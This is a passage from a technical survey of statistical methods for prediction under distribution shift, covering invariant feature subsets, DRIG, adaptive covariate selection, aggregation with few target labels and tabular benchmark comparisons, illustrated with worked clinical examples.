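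In the example with unequal variances, the second hospital's extra risk is vw², where w is the weight on X3. With equal ω_e, DRIG sets w = 1/(3 + γv). If v = 1 and γ = 5, DRIG gives X3 a weight of 1/8, and anchor regression gives it 1/4. If the error variance of X3 then rises by 2.5 in the target, DRIG has a risk of 0.44, while anchor regression has a risk of 0.50, which is no better than dropping X3.

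DRIG's guarantee has the same form as anchor regression's. Let S_e be the matrix of average squares and products of the noise terms in source e, with 0 for the reference source. DRIG has the lowest worst-case risk among linear predictors over every target whose own matrix is at most

S_0 + γ Σ_e ω_e (S_e − S_0).

DRIG protects against changes in means and variances, including changes in Y and in hidden causes. The main theorem requires a reference source whose noise is no larger than the others' in any direction, though Shen and colleagues also give a weaker condition. If the sources differ only in their means and the reference source has no shift, DRIG reduces to anchor regression. Group DRO, which minimises the largest source risk, has no parameter like DRIG's γ, so it cannot protect beyond the shifts in the sources.

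### Measuring the shift without outcomes

Anchor regression and DRIG both require the analyst to choose γ before seeing the target. The analyst can base this choice on the features of target patients, even if none of those patients has a diagnosis yet.

In the four-feature example, X3 and X4 differ only by noise and the shift, so the average of X3 − X4 over target patients estimates the shift. With 100 patients, the standard error is 0.14. Subtracting this estimate from X3 before using the full-feature predictor reduces the risk to about 0.335, almost the lowest achievable, however large the shift is.

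This correction relies on knowing that Y and X4 have kept their mechanisms. Suppose instead that Y rises by t for given causes, while X4 starts reading too low by t. The features then have the same distribution as before, but now X3 is right and the correction makes the predictions too low. Only the target patients' outcomes could distinguish the two cases, so collecting features from more of these patients would not help.

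Shen and colleagues' method, DRIG-A, uses target features to set γ and the weights ω_e automatically. It chooses the mixture of source differences that best reproduces the variances and covariances of those features. Suppose that the variance of X3 is 4 in the first hospital, 5 in the second and 6.5 in the target, with nothing else changed. The target's variance exceeds the first hospital's by 2.5 times the difference between the two hospitals. DRIG-A therefore gives X3 a weight of 1/8, which is the best possible weight for that target. If the target has shifted in a direction in which the sources don't differ, no mixture will match the shift.

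### Learning which features suit which shift

Zuo and Wang use unlabelled target data to choose between whole subsets. Their method, *environment-adaptive covariate selection*, learns from many sources which subset tends to work for which pattern of features:

1. For each candidate subset, fit one predictor on the pooled source data.
2. Summarise the features of each source, for example by their means, standard deviations and correlations.
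3. Record which predictor has the lowest error in each source.
4. Train a classifier to predict that best subset from the summary.
5. In the target, compute the same summary and use the subset that the classifier selects.

In the earlier example with a hidden cause C1, an observed cause C2 and a proxy X, the proxy stops helping once Var(X) − Var(C2) exceeds a threshold. Both variances can be computed without outcomes, so the classifier can learn this rule. In simulations with 100 sources for each of three types of shift and 100 cases per source, the classifier chose the better subset in 97.0% of targets. This fell to 90.5% with five sources per type and to 89.0% with five cases per source.

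Zuo and Wang prove that the expected excess risk over the best candidate is at most a constant times

√[(log K + log(1/η))/n] + 1/√m,

with probability at least 1 − η, where K is the number of candidate subsets, n the cases per source and m the number of sources. Each source is a single training example for the classifier, so halving the second term takes four times as many sources. Two hospitals would be far too few.

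The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the summary determines which subset is best. It can fail because the summary is too crude: with only the standard deviation of X, the classifier's success rate was 83.2%. It can also fail however detailed the summary is. Suppose that in one target the variance of C1 rises by 4, and in another the noise in X rises by the same amount. In this Gaussian example, C2 and X have exactly the same joint distribution in both targets, but the better subset differs:

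| Change in the target | Risk with C2 alone | Risk with C2 and X |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of C1 rises by 4 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Variance of the noise in X rises by 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

A classifier trained on sources with a noisy proxy would drop X in both cases, which would more than double the risk in the first. The simulations avoid this problem because they shift only the mean of C1 and leave the variances unchanged.

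The second assumption is that the sources and the target are independent draws from the same population of environments, so the classifier has seen shifts like the target's. Zuo and Wang tested what happens otherwise by limiting the size of the shifts in training, while the targets still had shifts of up to 4:

| Largest shift in training | Targets where the method chose the better subset |
|---|---|
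| 4.0 | 97.0% |
| 2.0 | 95.2% |
| 1.6 | 90.6% |
| 1.2 | 79.4% |
| 0 | 78.6% |

This drop is expected, because leaving out the proxy helps only when its noise shift exceeds √2 (about 1.41), and a training limit of 1.2 gives the classifier hardly any examples from which to learn to leave it out. If shift sizes are spread evenly between 0 and 4, a rule that always keeps the proxy would be right in 78.5% of targets, almost exactly the success rate in the last row. With narrow training data, the method therefore does no better than a fixed subset, and it fails in the targets where that subset is most harmful.

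Zuo and Wang suggest comparing the method with the best fixed subset on held-out sources, and using the fixed subset if the method does no better. This guards against uninformative summaries but not against a new kind of shift, because the held-out sources would not contain it either. Requiring every candidate subset to include the known causes has the same limitation. This requirement raised the success rate from 92.5% to 95.2% when the training outcomes were very noisy, but made no difference when the training shifts were too small.

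### When the outcome's own mechanism shifts

All of these adaptive methods use relationships learned in the sources. If the mechanism of Y changes in the target, no subset is invariant, but part of the relationship may still carry over. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, look for cases where the probability of each class can be written as

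P_e(Y = y | X_S = x) = ρ_y(x, ψ_e(x)).

The function ρ_y is the same in every environment, so the analyst can learn it from the sources. The function ψ_e may differ between environments, but it involves only features, so the analyst can estimate it in the target without observing outcomes. This is called *environment-label separation*.

With two classes, the method needs one child C of Y whose mechanism does not shift. Let g_1(x) be the average of C among people with the disease and features x, and g_0(x) the average among people without it. Both are the same everywhere. In the target, the average of C at x mixes the two groups:

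m(x) = p(x) g_1(x) + [1 − p(x)] g_0(x),

where p(x) is the unknown probability of disease. Solving for it gives

p(x) = [m(x) − g_0(x)] / [g_1(x) − g_0(x)].

Suppose that, at a given level of sun exposure, a symptom score averages 8 in people with the disease and 2 in people without it, in both the source and the target. If the average over everyone with that exposure is 2.6 in the source, 10% of them have the disease. If it is 3.5 in the target, the proportion there is (3.5 − 2)/6 = 25%. The analyst can calculate this increase in risk without any diagnoses from the target.

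The formula does not use a patient's own symptom score, but we can include it with Bayes' rule because the distribution of the score given disease status and exposure is the same in both environments. Suppose the score is normal with a standard deviation of 3 in each group. For a patient with a score of 8, the probability of disease is 71% with the target's prior of 25%, but 45% with the source's prior of 10%.

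This advantage depends on the symptom being stable. If clinicians in the target record the score 0.6 points higher for everyone, the estimate of 25% becomes 35%. This error would be six times as large if the two group averages differed by 1 point instead of 6. An estimate below 0% or above 100% is a sign that an assumption has failed or that the data are too noisy, but many wrong estimates will look plausible.

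Goddard and Xiang prove that the separation holds if S contains the other parents of C and no descendants of Y, and if g_1 and g_0 differ. Y may have hidden causes as long as they do not also affect C directly. With L classes, each x has L − 1 unknown probabilities, so the method needs L − 1 unshifted children whose class averages give non-redundant equations. With fewer such children, they assume a logistic form for the probabilities and fit that instead, which they call a heuristic.

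The analyst must also find suitable C and S. The algorithm tries every combination and scores each by its estimated error in the target, plus a penalty if the average error in predicting C differs between sources. The estimated error is one minus the average probability of the predicted class, so a wrong choice of C that produces overconfident probabilities can score well. The penalty has to exclude such choices, but it is computed only from the sources. Goddard and Xiang bound the target error, but the bound includes a term for how much the class averages of C change between source and target, and nobody can estimate that term without target outcomes. Their theory also assumes exact invariance, and they leave small violations to future work.

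### Invariance within groups of environments

A relationship may also be stable in some environments and different in others. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, use the following example:

Y = X1 + cX2 + noise, X3 = Y + noise.

The coefficient c is 1 in some environments and −1 in others. Within each environment, X1, X2 and the noise in Y have the same variance, but that variance differs between environments, which makes X3 unstable as a predictor. A method that requires one rule for all environments can use only X1. If the analyst first groups the environments by the value of c, both X1 and X2 are stable within each group. In an environment where the variance is 1, using both features instead of X1 alone lowers the risk from 2 to 1.

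This works only if the analyst knows which group the target belongs to. Using the wrong group's rule gives a risk of 5, so grouping beats the cautious predictor on average only if the analyst picks the right group more than 75% of the time. Unlabelled target data can help identify the group, because the covariance between X2 and X3 has the same sign as c. This makes X3 useful even though its own relationship to Y is unstable.

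Finding the groups among the sources is harder. With 20 sources, a given source belongs to 524,288 possible groups, and Choraria and colleagues note that without further information the search grows exponentially with the number of sources. They therefore use outside information, such as the year of data collection, and assume that environments close in time behave alike. Their theory then requires enough sources that resemble the target. If only one source in ten does, the analyst needs roughly ten times that many in total.

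Small groups also give weaker evidence of invariance. If the variances are the same throughout a group, X3 looks stable too, and the method has no basis for excluding it. Choraria and colleagues therefore also try a version that fits the predictor to all the sources but applies the invariance penalty only within the group. This uses more data but adds no evidence about which features are stable. They concede that ordinary pooling would probably beat both grouped and global invariance in the simplified model behind their first theorem, where every feature is a cause of Y.

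*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns the groups during training. The method uses neural network representations and requires the distribution of the representation given the outcome to be the same across environments, whereas an invariant subset requires this of the outcome given the features. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues prove that if exact invariance is achievable at the optimum for every set of environments, adding an environment cannot increase the information that the best representation carries about the outcome. This parallels the earlier result that the invariant family can only shrink as environments are added.

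The model contains several small networks, called experts, and a router that decides how much each expert contributes to each prediction. For each expert and class, the method enforces invariance mainly between environments where the router assigns many cases of that class to that expert. Nobody has to specify the groups in advance. But the router uses only the input, so it treats two targets alike if they have the same features, even when those features relate differently to the outcome.

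It is also unclear how much the learned groups contribute. On PACS, a collection of photographs and artwork, Nguyen and colleagues report 89.1% accuracy for the same architecture without an invariance penalty and 89.0% with the penalty applied within learned groups. Accuracy rose to 90.9% only after they added terms that made the router's choices more decisive and spread the cases more evenly among the experts. Training took two to six times as long as it did for an existing mixture-of-experts model built on the same kind of network, depending on how the method measured differences between environments.

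## Choosing with a few labelled samples from the target

A few target patients with known diagnoses can show whether the outcome's own mechanism has changed, because the candidate predictors can be tested on them directly. Unlabelled target data cannot show this. Kostin and colleagues ask how many such labels an analyst needs before a list of possibly invariant subsets improves the predictions. This depends mainly on the risk margin Δ, the difference in target risk between a candidate and the best candidate. A few labels can be enough when the margins are large. When the margins are small, no method can reliably find the better candidate from a few labels, but choosing the wrong one raises the target risk only slightly.

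### The setting and two simple strategies

The analyst has n_P labelled cases from the source, n_Q labelled cases from the target (usually far fewer) and a list of candidate subsets. The list may come from a causal graph or from invariance tests. Without such knowledge, it contains all 2^d subsets of the d features. Kostin and colleagues always add the full set to the list. The analyst fits a linear regression on the source data for each subset, and wants a predictor with low excess risk in the target, measured against the best linear predictor from all the features. Risk is measured on only one target, so guarding against shifts that did not happen there has no benefit.

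One simple strategy is to ignore the source data and regress the target labels on all the features. This *target-only regression* has an excess risk of order d/n_Q. A method that uses source data and does worse than this suffers from *negative transfer*.

Another is to measure every candidate's error on the target labels and pick the lowest. Its guaranteed excess risk is that of the best candidate plus a term of order

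√(log M / n_Q),

where M is the number of candidates. With ten features, all 1,024 subsets on the list and 200 target labels, this term is 0.19 if we set the constant to one. The corresponding figure for target-only regression is 10/200 = 0.05. So even if the list contains a perfect candidate, the guarantee for picking from it is worse than the guarantee for ignoring the source altogether.

### Why picking one candidate is slow

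Suppose the mean squared difference between two candidates' predictions is δ², and the noise in Y has variance 1. With n labels, the difference between their average squared errors has a standard error of about 2δ/√n. If the candidates disagree a lot, their risks can differ by roughly 1/√n without the labels showing which is better, so choosing between them will often add that much risk.

No other way of picking a single candidate avoids this. *Learning by mirror averaging* (Juditsky, Rigollet and Tsybakov, 2008) constructs problems with M candidates and n labels in which one candidate is better than the rest by an amount of order √(log M / n). It proves that every rule that returns a single candidate loses an amount of this order on average in at least one of these problems. The paper's own method averages the candidates and loses only an amount of order log M / n. With eight candidates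 and 100 labels, the two expressions are 0.14 and 0.02.

Averaging works because of the identity behind stabilised regression. Under squared loss, the risk of the equal average of two predictors is the mean of their risks minus δ²/4, where δ² is the mean squared difference between their predictions. The disagreement that makes it hard to choose between the predictors therefore lowers the risk of their average. In the four-feature example at t = 1.2, the full-feature predictor has a target risk of 0.493 and {1,2,4} has 0.500. Their predictions differ by t²/9 + 1/6 = 0.327 in mean square, so their average has a risk of 0.415. This is 0.078 below the better candidate's risk, while the two candidates' risks differ by only 0.007.

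Equal weights would be a poor choice if one candidate were much worse, so the weights have to depend on the data. *Q-aggregation* (the Q is unrelated to the target distribution Q) chooses non-negative weights that add up to 1 and minimise

½ (error of the weighted average) + ½ (weighted average of the candidates' errors).

The left half favours mixtures that fit well, and the right half favours putting weight on candidates that predict well alone. With unlimited target data, the method would give the full set a weight of 0.70 at t = 1 and 0.52 at t = 1.2. For t ≥ 2.12, it would give all the weight to {1,2,4}.

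Lecué and Rigollet (2013), in *Optimal learning with Q-aggregation*, prove that the method achieves the best possible order both on average and with high probability. An older method, exponential weights, multiplies a candidate's weight by a factor that shrinks exponentially with its error. It achieves the order log M / n on average, but does badly too often to achieve it with high probability. The mixture can also be simple. According to *Deviation optimal learning using greedy Q-aggregation* (2012), a version that adds one candidate at a time reaches the optimal order after two steps.

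Picking the lowest error does work eventually. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, show that if outcomes and predictions lie between 0 and 1, the rule finds a best candidate with probability at least

1 − M exp(−nΔ²/8),

where Δ is the smallest margin of any inferior candidate. For a fixed margin, the chance of failure therefore shrinks exponentially. But the exponent contains Δ², so with eight candidates and a margin of 0.1, this formula asks for about 4,060 labels to guarantee 95% success. The square-root result describes a harder situation, in which the worst margin for each sample size gets smaller as the sample grows. Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that Q-aggregation does well by both standards, while several other averaging methods never commit fully to the best candidate.

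### The procedure

Kostin and colleagues combine a comparison with target-only regression and repeated averaging. Let α be the failure probability that the analyst accepts.

1. Fit every candidate on the source data, and split the target labels into two halves.
2. Fit the target-only regression on one half. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ from it, in mean square, by more than C₁(d + log(1/α))/n_Q. If no candidate is left, return the target-only regression.
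3. On the other half, combine the K remaining candidates by aggregation.
4. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ from the aggregate's by more than C₂(log K + log(1/α))/n_Q.
5. If step 4 discarded nothing, return the aggregate. If it discarded everything, return the candidate closest to the aggregate. Otherwise, go back to step 3 with the survivors.

Step 2 guards against negative transfer. The target-only regression is probably within order d/n_Q of the best linear predictor, so a candidate equally close to the regression also has excess risk of order d/n_Q. The idea comes from transfer learning for classification, where the retained set is called a weak confidence set. *Help Me Help You* (2024) gives a version whose width depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is.

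Step 2 may also leave only a few subsets that predict well enough in the target, even if the analyst starts with all 2^d. If K subsets remain, the later steps work on a scale of log K / n_Q, which is much finer than d/n_Q when K is small. With 50 features and three remaining subsets, the scale is 1.1/n_Q instead of 50/n_Q.

The rule for an empty list in step 5 can return a predictor with higher risk than the average. At t = 1.2, the equal average of the two predictors in the example differs from each of them by 0.08 in mean square. If both survive step 2 and the threshold in step 4 is below 0.08, step 4 discards both and step 5 returns the closer one. Its risk is about 0.49 or 0.50, while the average has a risk of 0.415. With few enough labels, the threshold would be above 0.08 and the procedure would return the average. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares the procedure with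 the best single candidate, not the best mixture.

The analyst also has to set C₁ and C₂. The theorem requires them to exceed multiples of constants that depend on the range and conditioning of the data. These constants are hard to know in advance. In their real-data experiments, Kostin and colleagues set both C₁ and C₂ to an upper estimate of the residual variance, but acknowledge that this may not meet the requirement.

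### What the theorem guarantees

With probability at least 1 − α, the excess risk of the result is at most the smaller of two quantities:

C(d + log(1/α))/n_Q  and  ε + Δ_max + 3r(n_P).

The quantity on the left is the rate of target-only regression, so the procedure avoids negative transfer up to the constant C. On the right,

- ε is the excess risk that the best candidate would have with unlimited source data;
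- r(n_P) is the error from having only n_P source cases, and it shrinks like √(d/n_P);
- Δ_max is the largest margin among the candidates that the procedure may fail to reject, namely those with Δ ≤ c₀(ε + r_agg + r(n_P)), where r_agg is the aggregation error, of order (log K + log(1/α))/n_Q.

If every inferior candidate has a margin above that threshold, Δ_max is zero. The analyst then does as well as someone who knew the best candidate from the start, apart from the source error. The theorem doesn't require any candidate to be invariant, so causal knowledge matters only because it can put an accurate candidate on a short list.

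The source error is larger when the target's features lie far from the source's. The formula for r(n_P) multiplies d/n_P by λ, the largest ratio of target to source mean square over all linear combinations of the features. In the four-feature example, λ = 1 + 8t²/3, which is 25 at t = 3. With two candidates, 1,000 source patients, α = 0.05 and the constant set to one, r(n_P) is 1.07, more than twice the total risk of {1,2,4}. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 80,000 source patients. The bound is probably very pessimistic here, because the source regressions in the simulations below also used 1,000 cases and worked well.

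The theorem requires two assumptions about the data. The first is that features and outcomes are bounded, which the high-probability guarantees for aggregation require. For unbounded noise with thin tails, such as Gaussian noise, Kostin and colleagues cite a weaker guarantee with an extra factor of log n_Q. The second assumption is that no linear combination of the features is close to zero everywhere. Without it, the data would not determine the regression weights, and λ could be infinite.

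The target sample must also reach a minimum size, so that distances between predictors in the sample reflect their distances in the population. This minimum is of order

(B²/λ_min) log(d/α),

where B is the greatest possible length of the feature vector and λ_min is the smallest mean square of any linear combination with weights of unit length. The ratio B²/λ_min is never below d, so the minimum grows at least as fast as d log d. It can be much larger. For the four-feature example with uniform noise, t = 0 and α = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,100 labels with its constant set to one. The proof also relies on a bound for linear regression whose own condition grows at least like d³, and the theorem does not list this condition. A sharper regression bound would probably remove it.

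The minimum number of labels does not depend on the accuracy the analyst wants. To reach an excess risk of 0.01 with 50 features, target-only regression needs about 50/0.01 = 5,000 labels, again with constants set to one. The procedure needs on the order of 50 log 50, or about 200, if the list contains a candidate with an excess risk that low, the other candidates are clearly worse, and source data are plentiful.

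### How few labels are too few

Kostin and colleagues also prove that some problems are impossible to solve with fewer than about 1/Δ labels. Suppose there are two equally common types of patient. In one possible target, the outcome averages √Δ for type A and 0 for type B, and in the other these averages are swapped. Each candidate is right for one of the targets, and nothing in the source data indicates which target is real. The wrong candidate's risk is higher by exactly Δ.

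With noise of variance 1, the two targets produce very similar data. For any rule that picks one of the candidates, there is a target in which it picks the wrong one with probability at least

½(1 − ½√(n_Q Δ)).

With n_Q = 1/(16Δ), this is 7/16, almost as bad as tossing a coin.

A second theorem uses the same idea with a yes-or-no outcome and covers every method, including averages and predictors that don't use the candidates. If n_Q is at most 3/(28Δ), then in at least one of the two targets the excess risk is Δ/8 or more with probability at least 3/8. Averaging can therefore reduce the excess risk by at most a constant factor.

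These bounds are for the hardest problems with a given margin. An analyst who knows more about the target, for example that X4 has not shifted, may need fewer labels.

### Label counts in the four-feature example

Suppose the analyst is choosing between {1,2,4} and all four features. Their excess risks are 1/6 and t²/9, and the margin Δ is the difference between them. The table sets the constant in the lower bound to one, which gives 1/Δ labels. The last column is for directly comparing the two predictors' errors on the labelled patients. It gives the number of labels at which the expected difference equals one standard error, so the comparison is right about 84% of the time.

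| Shift t | Better set | Its excess risk ε | Margin Δ | 1/Δ | Labels for a difference of one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.111 | 0.056 | 18 | 138 |
| 1.2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.160 | 0.007 | 150 | about 11,000 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 0.167 | 0.833 | about 1 | about 2 |

The counts of 18, 150 and 1 are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Multiplying them by 3/28, the explicit constant in the theorem for all methods, gives about 2, about 16 and less than 1.

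The choice is hardest at t = 1.2, just below the point where the two predictors have equal risk, but a mistake there raises the risk by only about 1%. At t = 3, a mistake raises it from 0.50 to 1.33, but a few labels are usually enough to prevent one. If an analyst picks the predictor with the lower error on 20 labels, wrong choices add roughly 0.003 to the expected risk at t = 1.2 and 0.001 at t = 3. The increase peaks at about 0.03 near t = 1.7, where mistakes are still fairly common and raise the risk noticeably.

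The 18 labels in the table for t = 1 may not be enough. Kostin and colleagues prove that order 1/Δ labels suffice for two candidates, once n_Q is above the minimum and source data are unlimited, but only if the better candidate is itself accurate. Its excess risk ε must be at most a small fraction of Δ, or at most of order 1/n_Q. The first condition fails at both t = 1, where ε is twice Δ, and t = 1.2, where it is 24 times Δ. With constants set to one, the second condition would require n_Q to be at most 9 at t = 1, while the margin requires at least 18.

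At t = 3, ε is a fifth of Δ, but the constants in the proof require it to be at most about 1/25 of Δ. The example meets that requirement only for shifts below about 0.24 or above about 6.2, though a tighter proof might cover more shifts. For shifts between those values, the theorem still limits the excess risk to a constant multiple of ε, plus terms that shrink with more data, but it doesn't guarantee that the better candidate is chosen.

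The condition matters, as the last column of the table shows. In the constructions used to prove the lower bounds, the mean squared difference between the two candidates' predictions is exactly Δ, so their disagreement adds little noise to the comparison. In the example at t = 1, this difference is 0.28, five times the margin. Comparing errors directly then requires a number of labels closer to 1/Δ² than to 1/Δ.

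### What a larger shift makes easier

In the four-feature example, the risk of every unstable subset grows with t², while the risk of every invariant subset stays constant. Kostin and colleagues prove that the same holds in any linear model with additive shifts and no hidden common causes, apart from exceptional coefficient values where effects cancel. When the shift is large enough, the unstable subsets therefore have higher risk than the invariant ones, and the number of labels needed to tell them apart falls like 1/t², down to the minimum sample size.

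The gap may appear only at larger values of t. The eight subsets that contain X1 passed the comparison between two sources. Among them, the worst stable candidate, {1,2}, has a risk of 1, and the unstable set {1,3,4} has a lower risk until t = 3.9. If the list contains all sixteen subsets, the risk of {3,4} stays below 1 until t = 5.3. Before that point, some unstable sets predict better than the causes alone, and the analyst has no reason to reject them.

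Beyond that point, the guarantee bounds the risk only by that of the worst stable candidate on the list. With a list of eight or sixteen subsets, the bound is 1, the risk of predicting from the two causes. An analyst who knows the graph and the shift set can restrict the list to {1,2,4} and the full set, which lowers the bound to 1/2.

Large shifts help protect against unstable features, but they don't help find useful stable ones. Choosing {1,2,4} over {1,2}, for example, depends on the margin between their errors, which is 1/2 at every t because the shift affects neither error. When the errors are compared directly, this margin equals one standard error at about six labels, whether t is 3 or 30. If X4 were a weaker symptom, with noise of variance 9 instead of 1, the margin would be 0.1, and no shift in the other features would increase it.

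### Simulations with four and eight labels

Kostin and colleagues simulated the example in 3,000 runs, with 1,000 source cases and either four or eight target labels. They gave the procedure three lists of subsets: one with just {1,2,4} and the full set, one with the eight subsets that contain X1, and one with all sixteen subsets.

For small shifts, all three lists gave nearly the same risk, which followed that of the full-feature predictor. For large shifts, the risk for all three approached 1/2, the risk of {1,2,4}, even when the list contained every subset. This is better than the guarantee for the longer lists, which allows a risk of 1.

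At medium shifts, the procedure could not reliably reject the unstable candidates with four labels, and its median risk rose above that of the best invariant predictor. The rise was generally larger for longer lists. It was much smaller with eight labels. This matches the calculation for 20 labels above, where the expected loss was also highest at medium shifts.

These sample sizes are far below the theorem's minimum. After the split, each half contains two or four patients, and the target-only regression has four weights to estimate. The good results therefore suggest that the procedure can work at sample sizes the theorem does not cover, at least with four features and a simple shift. The curves show medians, with bands from the 16th to the 84th percentile, so a serious failure in one run out of ten might not be visible.

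### The price of a long list

The bound also contains log K, where K is the number of candidates that remain after the comparison with target-only regression. Kostin and colleagues leave open whether this factor is necessary, especially when the margins are large. Their lower bounds involve only two candidates, so they cannot resolve this question.

The factor matters because a list guaranteed to contain the best subset for every possible target can provably require all 2^d subsets, even if the analyst knows the graph and the shift set. If most of these subsets remain on the list, log K is close to 0.7d, and the procedure has little advantage over target-only regression.

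For arbitrary predictors, some factor of this kind is unavoidable. Mourtada, Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy (2023), in *Local Risk Bounds for Statistical Aggregation*, cite a standard result that, for every method, there are problems with M candidates where the expected loss is at least of order log M / n. But they also prove that Q-aggregation often does better. Leaving out constants, its loss is at most

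(1/n) [log Σ_j exp(−nΔ_j) + log(1/α)],

where the sum runs over all the candidates and Δ_j is the margin of candidate j. The best candidate contributes 1 to the sum, and candidates with large margins contribute almost nothing.

Suppose there are 256 candidates, so log M is 5.5. If all the inferior ones have the same margin Δ, the logarithm of the sum is 3.6 at n = 2/Δ and 0.01 at n = 10/Δ. The factor disappears only after n has passed about log M / Δ, so separating the best candidate from many equally bad ones still takes about that many labels. If only one inferior candidate has margin Δ and the rest have margins of 10Δ, the logarithm is already 0.13 at n = 2/Δ.

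This suggests that the harm from a long list of candidates depends on how many are nearly as good as the best. That may not hold for Kostin and colleagues' procedure, because its threshold for rejecting candidates still contains log K.

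## Comparing invariant and full-feature predictors on real data

Researchers choose the shift in a simulation, which largely determines which predictor wins, but they have less control over the outcome with real data. Full-feature predictors did best in the largest comparison on survey and hospital records, while restricted predictors have done best in laboratory experiments where researchers deliberately broke some of the relationships between variables. Interpreting either result requires knowing how the researchers set up the comparison.

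### What a fair comparison needs

Data from the test environments must not be used to fit the predictors, choose the subset or set the tuning parameters. Random patients held out from the source hospitals are no substitute for new environments. The number of test environments also matters more than the number of cases, because even a million patients from one new hospital show only one shift.

Both predictors should also come from the same class of models. If a neural network with every feature beats a linear regression on the invariant ones, the reason may be that the network can fit curves. Kühne and colleagues avoid this problem in their laboratory test by fitting the same kind of random forest to each fixed feature set.

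Average error can hide the failures that invariance is supposed to prevent. Suppose we test two predictors from the four-feature example in nine hospitals, where the shift t is 0 in four, 1 in another four and 3 in the last. The average risk is 0.494 for the full-feature predictor and 0.500 for {1,2,4}, so the two look about equal if a study reports only the average. The full-feature predictor has the lower risk in eight hospitals, but its risk in the ninth is 1.33, while the risk of {1,2,4} never exceeds 0.50.

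Many papers also report the *shift gap*, which is accuracy in the target minus accuracy in the source. This gap is a poor basis for choosing a predictor. At t = 1.22 the full set and {1,2,4} have the same target risk of 0.50, yet only the full set appears to deteriorate, because its source risk was 0.33.

Finally, one needs to know what kind of shift separates the environments. If the shift preserves the discarded features' relationship to the outcome, the invariant predictor cannot outperform the full-feature one, and the comparison does not show how it would perform under a shift that changes that relationship.

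### Sixteen tabular tasks

The first large comparisons used images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in 2020 that no method designed for new domains systematically beat ordinary training on pooled data. Gardner and colleagues found a similar result in 2023 with TableShift, a benchmark of prediction tasks on tabular data. Both studies compared training algorithms. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared sets of features instead.

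They took 14 tasks from TableShift and two from earlier work, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task they consulted the research literature and sorted the features into overlapping groups:

- *causal* features almost certainly affect the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects them;
- *arguably causal* features include all of these, plus features whose effect is plausible but uncertain or might run both ways;
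- *anti-causal* features are almost certainly effects of the outcome.

The groups differ greatly in size:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood lead exposure | 7 | 6 | 5 | none |
| Public health coverage | 19 | 16 | 8 | none |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

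Nastl and Hardt trained a range of models on each group, including tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for robustness. They tuned each method over 50 trials and chose among the models by validation accuracy in the training domains, without using outcomes from the new domain.

In all 16 tasks, predictors with every feature were more accurate than those with only causal features, both in the training domains and in the new ones. Predictors with the arguably causal features fell in between. Even the shift gap was no smaller for the causal predictors. Moving single features between groups did not change these findings.

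Methods that search for invariance automatically didn't help either. IRM and REx mostly performed within the range of standard models trained on the two causal sets. Invariant causal prediction and a classic algorithm for learning causal graphs either failed to run or selected features that did no better than the authors' selection. But only eight of the tasks had at least two sizeable training domains, which methods such as IRM need.

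Sixteen wins out of 16 is strong evidence about tasks like these, but the results are not fully independent, because the tasks draw on only 11 data sources and four tasks use the American Community Survey. Each task has a single out-of-domain test set, so the main comparison does not show how the predictors did in the worst subgroup or region.

The size of the advantage varies too. In the diabetes task, the plotted accuracies in the new domain range only from about 82.5% to 83.5%, and the accuracy of a constant prediction falls within that range. Most people in the survey don't have diabetes, so predicting "no" for everyone is quite accurate, and accuracy doesn't separate the predictors well. In the income task, the range is about 20 percentage points, and the choice of features clearly matters.

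Nastl and Hardt also found that adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains. This fits the theory of invariant subsets better than their headline result suggests, since stable effects of the outcome likewise make the stable blanket more accurate than the parents. Their main comparison is of causal features with all features, so it omits the stable blanket, which the theory recommends for prediction.

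### What the causal labels can show

The diabetes task shows how much the causal sets omit. Its four causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin therapy can also cause weight gain. In theory, a causal set is guaranteed to be stable only if it contains all the causes. The domains in this task are racial groups, and if obesity is more common in one group than another at the same levels of the four features, the relationship between those features and diabetes will shift, even if diabetes develops in the same way in everyone.

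Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) base their reply on this point in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. For three of the tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full-feature predictors, they examined Nastl and Hardt's measurements of concept shift, a change in the relationship between a feature and the outcome. Many of the features with the largest shifts were labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, and age and difficulty with vision in the public coverage task. Many features outside the causal groups had shifted little or not at all. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either some labels are wrong or important common causes are missing, and that the full-feature models performed better because they could use the stable non-causal features.

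The second half of this explanation is convincing, but the first half is weaker because a plot that treats features one at a time cannot show whether a *set* is invariant. In the four-feature example, the intercept for predicting Y from a single feature changes between source and target by t for X1 and X2 (the two true causes), by t/2 for X4, and by only t/4 for X3 (the one shifted symptom). Judged individually, the causes look least stable and the shifted symptom looks most stable. We should therefore expect large shifts in individual causal features if several causes vary between domains, even when every label is correct.

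Machlanski and colleagues also simulated the comparison with one causal feature x and several non-causal features r:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise.

They trained on data with s = 1. With s = 1 in the test data as well, the full-feature predictor did better, and with s = −1 the causal one did. (The equation makes r an input to y, so it is better read as a description of the association than as a causal mechanism.) Intermediate values are easy to work out. If r is independent of x, b·r has mean 0 and variance v, and the noise has variance 1, then the test risks are

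- 1 + (1 − s)²v with all the features,
- 1 + s²v with x alone.

The causal predictor does better only when s is below 1/2, which means that the association with the non-causal features must lose more than half its strength, though it doesn't need to reverse. The full-feature predictor will always do better on a benchmark in which such associations weaken by 20% or 30%.

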